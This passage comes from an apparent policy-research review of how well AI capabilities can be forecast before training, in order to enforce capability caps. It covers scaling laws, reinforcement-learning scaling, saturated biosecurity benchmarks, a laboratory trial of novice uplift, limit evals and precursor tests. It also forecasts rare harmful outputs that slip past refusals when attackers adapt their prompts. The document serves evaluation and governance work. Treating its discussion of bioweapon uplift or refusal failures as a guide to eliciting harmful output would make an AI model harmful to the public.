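|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The ability dimensions did much better, but errors of 10 or 11 points would still be too large for many caps. Errors were smaller on two collections of agent tasks. On AgentBench, the typical error was 1.5 points for the held-out models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. On AgentBoard, it was 6 points for GPT-4, the only model held out. Ruan and colleagues also registered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They report that the forecasts for the emergent tasks remained accurate.

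These forecasts use a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, which don't exist until the model has been trained. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws do not carry over directly to pretraining. A developer could estimate θ and ν from its own earlier models and predict S from compute, but that forecast would depend on the training recipe staying the same.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Owen (2024) found an S-shaped curve worked best for predicting performance from compute alone. Owen also found that combined scores on BIG-Bench were predictable but scores on individual tasks were not. More complicated methods don't always predict better than those based on compute. The method in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates each model's underlying skills, had a slightly higher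 average error than a formula based on compute and the model's family.

### Forecasting the best agents

A cap is usually meant to stop the most capable models, so predicting how average models perform is not enough. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting the best scores at a given time or level of compute. It uses data on 38 models and six benchmarks, and repeatedly fits each method to older models and tests it on newer ones.

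Each method started from either training compute or the release date. Two methods predicted scores directly. The other four first predicted general ability, measured by either the main principal component or an Elo rating, which is based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The typical errors for the best models were as follows, in percentage points:

| Measure of general ability | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
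|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate method did not use the size of the training run. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the release date reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute. A regulator could use a forecast based on dates to see that someone is likely to reach a cap next year, but a developer could not use it to predict whether a particular run will do so, because two very different runs with the same release date would get the same forecast.

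Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast the scores of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they predicted that by January 2026 the best models would score 54% with simple software around them and 87% with the best available. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the corresponding forecasts were 55% and 66%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with their simple setup and 62% with the best public one, so its legality under a 50% cap would depend on the surrounding software.

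Pimpale and colleagues' best guess was that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, which tests the engineering side of AI research, around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. That range may be too narrow, since some of the periods used to test the methods were only two months long. They thought progress might be faster than predicted because the forecasts relied mostly on models from before developers began training them to reason at length.

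### The range of scores at equal compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate how high benchmark scores can go for a given amount of pretraining compute. They used results from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, most of them post-trained. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th-percentile score at each level of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the fitted score was 83% on IFEval (instruction following), 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

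Models with similar compute can score far below these limits. On MMLU-Pro, models that had only been pretrained were close to the limit, but on mathematics and instruction following they were well short of it. Compute is therefore a better guide to what developers can achieve with a model than to what a given version will score.

To test whether the limits hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Even an error that small could mean that 4% of new models exceed the limit, twice as many as intended, and those models matter most for a cap. Accounting for compute helped less than one might expect. Across all six benchmarks, the average error in this share was 2.2 points for the S-shaped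 curve and 3.6 for a single limit that ignored compute.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the score within reach of a 13-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics kept rising, from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Since the model size is the same, the gains must have come from other changes, such as more training text, better data and better post-training. A limit on model size based on the early mathematics scores would not have prevented the later gains in mathematics.

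These tests covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods. They are evidence about whether the relationship between compute and scores holds over time, but not about whether it extends to larger training runs.

### How a low average error can hide a large miss

The neural network built by Hu and colleagues, described earlier, had an average error of 1.99 points across 66 tasks, but its accuracy varied greatly by task, with an average error of 0.5 points on HellaSwag and 5.3 on BoolQ. On BoolQ, the network was not much better than always guessing the average score from the training data, which would have been off by 7.0 points.

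In the earlier example of a 60% forecast under a 70% cap, a developer who assumes the average error of 1.99 points would put the chance of exceeding the cap at about 1 in 30,000. If the ability is actually as hard to predict as BoolQ, the chance is about 1 in 15.

An average over 66 tasks can be low even if the errors on some tasks are much larger. If the error is 1.5 points on 65 of them and 34 points on the last, the average is still 1.99. Similarly, the network's 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the true scores overall, which is close to the target, but they could be too wide on most tasks and much too narrow on one.

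Forecasts of combined scores look good partly because errors cancel. Suppose forecasts for 50 tasks have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The error in the average score then has a standard deviation of 10/√50, or about 1.4 points. This may be why Owen could predict overall performance on BIG-Bench but not performance on individual tasks. This cancellation doesn't help when setting a cap on one ability.

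The shared dimensions that Ruan and colleagues found can also miss a single ability. They left 3% of the variance across eight benchmarks unexplained. If scores varied equally on all eight and the unexplained variance were all on one benchmark, it would be 24% of that benchmark's variance. If scores on that benchmark had a standard deviation of 20 points, the unexplained part would have a standard deviation of about 10. An ability unlike any of the eight could be even harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues also found three main dimensions in their data, but only the most important one rose clearly with compute. If a dangerous ability depends mostly on the other two, the size of a training run will predict it poorly.

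Forecasts may also be less accurate for the abilities regulators want to cap than for a typical benchmark, because few or no models may have shown those abilities. Before relying on a forecasting method, a regulator should therefore ask for its largest errors as well as its average error, and for its accuracy on the existing tasks most similar to the capped ability.

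## Forecasting the effect of reinforcement learning

Even a perfect forecast of a pretrained model's scores does not describe the finished model, because developers then train it further with reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. It also reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

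A pretraining law cannot account for the large gains in reasoning that DeepSeek's model made with that 3.75%. Under the first hypothetical law from earlier, adding 3.75% more compute to a run of 10^23 FLOP would lower the loss by less than 0.002 and raise the score on the hypothetical test by about 0.6 points.

### How a model learns from scored attempts

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token of existing text, so the text supplies the right answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task and a grader scores them, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running code against tests. An algorithm then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely. Because the model is now trained to get high scores, loss on text no longer measures its progress.

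GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If 4 succeed, the average score is 0.25. The simplest version of the algorithm then reinforces each success in proportion to 0.75, its distance above the average, and discourages each failure in proportion to 0.25, its distance below. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

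This makes the starting model very important. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it once in 100 has a 15% chance. The second model therefore has a success to learn from about nine times as often. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints like the ones they added to benchmarks could help make reinforcement learning predictable on a small scale, but they have not tested this.

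### What a forecast has to hold fixed

A forecast of the effect of reinforcement learning depends on which tasks the model practises. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) reports results from 849 models trained to use software tools. The researchers fitted a scaling law to the smaller runs and extrapolated to 16 times the compute. The average error on a normalised score was 0.03 when the law included the variety and complexity of the training tasks, and 0.17 when it included only the quantity of data.

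The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on how attempts are scored. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewarding an agent's intermediate steps instead of only the final outcome had the same effect as collecting 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts.

Another condition is the maximum length of each attempt. When Khatri and colleagues raised it from 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the fitted ceiling on the model's score rose from 61% to 64.5%, but early progress was slower. By their fitted curves, the model with short attempts had made about 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, while the model with long attempts had made only 12%. A developer who compared their scores at that point would have wrongly expected the model with short attempts to end up more capable.

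### Extending a run that has already begun

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, measured in GPU-hours. R₀ is the value of R at the start, and A is the ceiling that R approaches. C_mid is the compute at which R has risen halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply R rises.

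They tested the curve on 1,000 maths problems held out from their training dataset of about 53,000. For their largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to results up to 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. They continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the score levelled off near 65%.

That is an accurate forecast, but their published constants suggest it was a fairly easy one. Putting those constants into the formula shows how much of the total gain each model had already made when the forecast began:

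| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Share of gain by then | Extended to (GPU-hours) | Share of gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, large batches | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |
| 8 billion parameters, small batches | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |

In the largest run, the second 50,000 GPU-hours could have added only about 3 points. The choice of curve still mattered, since a power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%. But a developer who waited for 93% of the gain before forecasting the rest might already have a model above the capability cap.

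The curve also holds only if training stays stable and nobody improves the recipe. The researchers' original recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many attempts ran over the length limit. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, so a forecast made with the old recipe would have been too low, as can happen in pretraining.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran a harder test, because they included other kinds of task. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 maths problems, and in a second run added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted two curves to the first 200 training steps, then extended both runs to 350 steps, which nearly doubled the compute. One was Khatri's S-shaped curve. The other was a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

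R(C) = R₀ + B × log(C/C_ref)

Here R₀ is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and B is the slope. Both curves fitted the early results very well and were often almost indistinguishable. Later, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the other run levelled off below it. A forecaster could not have predicted from the early results which would happen.

The forecasts were reliable for maths but much less so for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also gave a Gemma model the same maths training, and its scores on many tasks outside maths moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's. If a cap covers an ability that the developer does not train directly, it may be hard to predict even whether that ability will improve or get worse.

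*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares methods for forecasting the rest of a run from its early logs. One method's error was 83% of the error from assuming that the latest score would persist when it used the first 20% of a run, and 59% when it used the first half. Another method was more accurate than that assumption on one set of 96 runs but less accurate on another set of 54, so a method's success on one set of runs is weak evidence that it will work on another.

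### Predicting a run before it begins

A cap that applies beforehand requires a forecast made with no results from the run itself. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, came closer to this by predicting a large model from smaller ones. They trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems and fitted

log(L) = −k(N) × log(C) + E(N), where k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

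L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, C is reinforcement learning compute, and N is the model's number of parameters. The slope k measures how fast errors fall as compute grows. It increases with model size but levels off towards K, reaching half of K at N₀ parameters. E sets the level of the line.

The researchers fitted the law to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The prediction closely matched the result. This is better evidence for a cap than extending a curve within one run, but the larger model was only 2.25 times the size of the largest one used to fit the law, and its pretraining was already complete. The researchers also predicted only the slope, and forecasting the score requires the level too.

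The same formula fitted Llama 3 models, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached about 50% on the held-out problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen. A developer with a new family of pretrained models would therefore need to estimate the constants again. Tan and colleagues found that training on maths did little to improve coding or science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

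Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, started the forecast one stage earlier. They pretrained small models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they derived a joint law:

R = f(L_pre) + g(N, T) × (log C − log C_ref)

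L_pre is the pretraining loss, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is again reinforcement learning compute. The function f gives the expected score at a reference value of C, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C beyond that. An ordinary scaling law can predict L_pre from N and T, so a developer could in principle estimate the final score before training anything.

Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. This relationship became stronger with more reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

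This design is the most relevant to a cap, but the test was easier than forecasting for a cap would be. Shen and colleagues checked the law by leaving out one run at a time and giving the law that run's actual pretraining loss. They also extrapolated to models of 2 billion parameters, twice the size of any they trained. Because short runs cannot show where an S-shaped curve will level off, they used a straight line, which could overestimate scores near a ceiling.

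Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions in two game environments for runs with up to 100 times more compute. An Elo rating was much more predictable than the average game score. Games have fixed rules and a clear score, and many abilities that a cap might cover lack these.

Coding agents are also harder to forecast because a pretrained model usually cannot operate the tools. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by replaying successful attempts by stronger models. They measured the probability that each pretrained model assigned to the step at which the software first passed its tests. This ranked ten models in almost the same order as their eventual scores on SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.964. For HumanEval, the short programming test that OpenAI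 used in its GPT-4 forecast, the correlation was −0.394.

A cap requires an estimate of a model's level of capability, though, and a ranking doesn't provide that. When Yu and colleagues gave three of the models identical fine-tuning, their order stayed the same, but they scored 7 to 10 points lower than the public versions. The method also needs a finished pretrained model and a stronger model that can already do the task.

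Other methods rely on earlier reinforcement learning. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) concludes that models that have already had such training are a better guide than signals available beforehand to which problems a new run will improve. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combines models trained on other rewards to approximate the result of training on a new one. These methods could help a developer repeat a familiar kind of training, but they help much less with the first model of its kind.

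### How much computation the model may use to answer

A reasoning model's score also depends on how many tokens and attempts it gets during a test. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A forecaster who knows only the average score on one attempt cannot calculate the average for N attempts, because that depends on how p varies between problems.

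Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score on one attempt while lowering its score on many attempts. Suppose it raises the model's success rate from 50% to 90% on nine problems out of ten, but lowers it from 1% to zero on the tenth. The score on one attempt rises from 45% to 81%, while the score on 1,024 attempts falls from almost 100% to 90%. Cheng and colleagues often saw this pattern, especially in mathematics, although both scores rose on one planning task. A pretrained model could therefore exceed a cap measured over many attempts even if the finished model would stay under it.

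Pretraining may matter more when a cap allows many attempts. In the larger chess models, reinforcement learning barely changed the score over 16 attempts and sometimes lowered it slightly, while further pretraining often raised it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that pretrained models that do better over many attempts generally still do so after reinforcement learning.

The length of a model's reasoning can also change abruptly during training. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta penalised its model for thinking too long. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. Meta calls its gains from reinforcement learning "smooth, predictable", but it published no earlier forecast to compare them with.

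A forecast for a capability cap should give a score for each permitted budget of tokens, attempts and parallel agents. Improvements that developers make after assessing the finished model would need a separate forecast.

### Whether regulators rely too much on pretraining scale

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most rules for advanced AI assume that larger pretraining runs drive progress. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26. Caputo expected limited supplies of text, chips and energy to slow pretraining, while companies found other ways to improve their models. More companies could then reach the frontier, and regulators could no longer find the important models by watching a few very large runs.

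The EU can also classify a model by its tested abilities or by a decision of the European Commission. Caputo thinks the compute figure will matter more in practice, because it gives officials with limited resources a clear place to look. A rule that counts training compute doesn't account well for the compute a model uses when answering.

Later experiments support the partial reply that more pretraining still raises ability on average, even after reinforcement learning. The chess results support this too. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout had a fitted ceiling of 71% and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models learned more efficiently, although the advantage grew more slowly above 32 billion parameters. The upper limits that Zhang and colleagues fitted to pretraining compute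 also support the reply, since most of their models had been post-trained.

An average relationship can help a regulator choose which runs to examine, but it cannot show that a particular run will stay under a cap. The relationship also shifts with the pretraining recipe, as it did between Meta's OPT and Llama 2 models. Meta says its newest recipe matches the capabilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick model with less than a tenth of the compute.

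## Dangerous abilities compared with benchmark scores

A developer could forecast every benchmark score correctly and still not know whether the finished model would exceed a capability cap. For example, a cap might apply to models that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that ability directly, so evaluators have to infer it. They use the model's answers to test questions to estimate how well it would do on realistic tasks, then how much a person would achieve with its help, and finally how much that would raise the chance of an attack.

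### Help with problems on a screen

In early 2025, models began to beat specialists on biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But experts write such questions in technical language, so a high score mostly shows what a model can tell someone who already knows what to ask.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With several leading models to consult, novices were about 4.2 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with the models also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

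The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. A benchmark can therefore overstate what a novice can do with a model, even when no laboratory work is involved. The 4.2 figure is also less reliable than it looks, because only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems.

### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with biology tasks in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only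 the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The trial had only nine successes in total, so its estimate of the models' effect is very uncertain. The 95% range for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the models might have cut a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplied them by 2.6. If a cap forbade any model that doubles a novice's chance of success, this result would not settle whether the tested models exceed it, even though Hong and colleagues tested existing models on real people. Researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% with a one-sided 5% test.

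Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, added after the main analysis, the researchers estimated that success on a typical task was 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect. That is fair if "large" means more than about 2.6 times, but a regulator might well set a cap lower than that.

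Expert judgement was a poor substitute for the trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the success rates before the results were known, and reported the findings in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
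| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Parry and colleagues also asked about the step from laboratory skill to actual harm, where the uncertainty is greatest. The median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. When the forecasters imagined a repeat trial in which AI raised novices' success fivefold, from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the risk roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

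### What the null result says about later models

The trial tested mid-2025 models with people who were still learning to use them. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate.

How far the result applies to newer models depends on why the novices failed. Better advice might not help them much if they lacked manual skill, but newer models could change the result if the novices failed because the models gave them bad advice.

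In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for an answer in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The success rate for the lab work was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

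Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and expect that later trials could show a larger effect. The 41% may overstate novices' manual skill, since people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work still helps. But Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

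After learning the results, the forecasters expected progress to be slow. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Their first forecasts were far off, so these predictions are weak evidence that progress will be slow.

Using benchmark scores to forecast how much models actually help people would require trials of several generations of models. This trial provides about one data point, which combines the effects of different models because participants could choose among many and received new ones as companies released them.

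### The zone of ambiguity

Developers face the same problem with their own finished models. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it announced a new version of its safety policy in February. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials had not resolved the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time each trial finished.

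The company's later judgements show how hard this is. In June 2026, Anthropic treated its model Mythos 5 as able to help make known weapons but not as having crossed its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the higher threshold had also changed by then, which makes judgements harder to compare over time.

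If evaluators can't tell whether a finished model has crossed a threshold, they also can't tell whether a forecast made before training was right. Forecasters then can't learn how large their errors are.

A company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous can add safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did. Under a cap, a regulator has to decide whether an ambiguous model counts as over the limit. If it does, the effective limit is the point at which easy tests can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, which may be far below the level set by the cap. If it doesn't, developers can keep building until someone proves that a model is dangerous, by which time it already exists.

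### How saturation removes the data

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that the publicly described benchmarks for biological risk have all saturated rapidly, including some designed to capture practical laboratory skills.

Under the first hypothetical law, a run of about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP reaches a loss of 1.80 and scores 98.7% on the hypothetical test from earlier. A run with 100 times as much compute reaches a loss of 1.75 and scores 99.5%. On a 200-question test, the difference is fewer than two questions. A forecast of "about 99%" would be correct for both models but would give almost no information about how much more dangerous the larger one might be.

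Saturation also keeps researchers from measuring how benchmark scores relate to the help new models give people in practice. Fitting a curve between the two requires models with different scores, which researchers don't have if every new model scores about 99%. A harder test separates the new models again, but few results are available at first, and older models may score too close to zero to add much.

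Old tests can still provide some information. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. Many tasks no longer separated the models, but a set of hard ones still did. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real risks. A forecaster could follow progress on those tasks alone, until they saturate too.

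Developers are also writing tests that look more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in older benchmarks may miss the ambiguity of real results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. Even with these more realistic tests, someone still has to show how the scores relate to what a person can do with the model.

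### Limit evals and precursor tests

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) anticipated that easy tests would stop being informative. He proposed "limit evals", the hardest evaluations of a dangerous ability that anyone could in principle run and use within about a year. In biology, the model might have to guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. The 2025 trial was fairly close to this kind of test, although its organisers supplied the laboratory, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them.

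A model that passes a limit eval might still be unable to cause harm outside the test. Karnofsky argues that developers would have no practical way left to check, so they should act on the assumption that there is a strong possibility the model could cause harm. This at least gives a regulator a rule for ambiguous cases.

But limit evals measure only existing models, and small models would probably all fail them, leaving no trend to extrapolate. Each test is also slow and expensive. METR says the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. It proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between, but only for releases that a company can partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model whose weights it has kept private. That kind of correction would come too late for a cap meant to stop a dangerous model from existing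 at all.

Precursor tests take fewer resources to run. They measure abilities that a model needs before it can have the dangerous ability, so failing them is evidence that the model lacks it. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) describes these as "but for" skills, without which a given action would be impossible, and arranges them in zones leading towards unacceptable risk. Under its proposal, developers would tell government institutes when a model first showed one of these skills.

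Precursor tests are the most promising of these remedies for a model that nobody has trained yet, although they also measure existing models. Small models may already have a precursor to some degree, and a developer could then extrapolate its growth with the methods described earlier. If a dangerous ability requires several skills, a planned model is no more likely to have the ability than to have the least likely of those skills. If a forecaster is 95% sure that the model will lack one essential skill, the chance that it will have the full ability is at most 5%.

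Testing for a precursor skill can rule out a dangerous ability only if that skill is essential to it. A person may be able to supply what the model lacks, or find it in a video or other software. Precursor tests also stop being useful for ruling out danger once models pass them, as has happened with biology quizzes. If a model has every known precursor skill, the tests can't show whether it can combine them.

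Replacing saturated tests takes work. In an outside review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of for the higher biology threshold dated from May 2026. A scaling forecast would require running evaluations on dozens of small models, and nobody can do that with labour-intensive ones.

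### Forecasting rare behaviours

Even a well-designed test may be too small to catch a rare failure. A model that refuses dangerous requests in 1,000 test conversations may comply once in a million, and a popular model receives far more requests than that. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from a small sample. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model produces a specified harmful output, even if it almost never does. They then extrapolate the highest of these probabilities to larger numbers of prompts with a law that can be written as

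−ln Q(n) = k × n^(−c)

Here Q(n) is the probability of producing the harmful output that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, and k and c are positive numbers fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the sample. If one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing that output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance, the law predicts that one in 10,000 has at least a 0.56% chance and one in 100,000 has at least a 2.1% chance.

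When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This can help spot a problem before release, but if the forecast is 2%, the true value could still be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. They extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000 and assumed that later prompts would resemble the test prompts, although attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. The method also predicts whether a model will give a harmful answer, which the 2025 trial shows can be very different from whether a novice will succeed in a laboratory.

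These forecasts are all about models that already exist. To apply the method to an untrained model, a developer would have to measure the same probabilities in a series of smaller models and extrapolate them over training compute as well. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4's coding results, but had to leave out the hardest problems. Jones and colleagues did not test whether harmful behaviours follow a similar trend as models grow.

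## How forecasts compared with the models that were released

Forecasts written down before a model existed are the closest available test of the kind of prediction a capability cap would require. Forecasters have very different information. A developer knows the planned size of the training run and the data and new methods it will use. Outside analysts usually have only published scores and release dates, so they extend the trend in past results. Others rely more on judgement, especially for milestones that no benchmark measures.

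A model can therefore score above the public trend without surprising its developer. Suppose the best existing model scores 150 on some index and the trend predicts 153 for the next one. After trying a new method on small models, the developer privately expects 160. If the model scores 161, the trend was off by 8 points and the developer by 1, but outsiders see only the 8-point error. If the developer had expected 170, the same score would have been a disappointment despite being above the trend.

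### The promise to register forecasts

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities" before large training runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal among developers. The GPT-4 forecasts had not quite met that standard, because OpenAI registered its coding predictions during training.

It is unclear whether OpenAI kept the promise, since it may have recorded forecasts internally without disclosing them. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, presents the release partly as a way to learn the model's strengths and limitations, and says the company was "still exploring its capabilities". Companies often write this way at a launch, so the remark is weak evidence about what OpenAI had predicted, but it suggests that the company did not think it knew everything the model could do.

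The public forecasts most like the ones OpenAI described came from other groups and were narrower. Marin Community registered a forecast of only the final loss of its largest Delphi model, not its abilities. Ruan and colleagues registered formulas for predicting task scores, but these require the finished model's scores on other benchmarks. To comply with a cap, a developer would have to commit to a task score for a frontier model before training starts, which is harder than making either of these forecasts.

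Companies may object that forecasts reveal their plans. A developer could avoid this by publishing a cryptographic hash of its forecast before a training run and the forecast itself afterwards. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, which lets anyone check later that the document hasn't changed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) already uses hashes this way for software flaws that are too dangerous to describe before someone fixes them. The developer would also have to say in advance how many forecasts it had made and commit to revealing all of them, because otherwise it could reveal only the accurate ones.

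### Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave the model only to selected partners for defensive security work, largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

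A developer who forecasts only the abilities it trains for would miss a gain like this one. But if security scores usually rise with general coding ability, the developer could forecast coding ability and then estimate security skill from it, much as two-step forecasts use predicted loss to estimate a task score.

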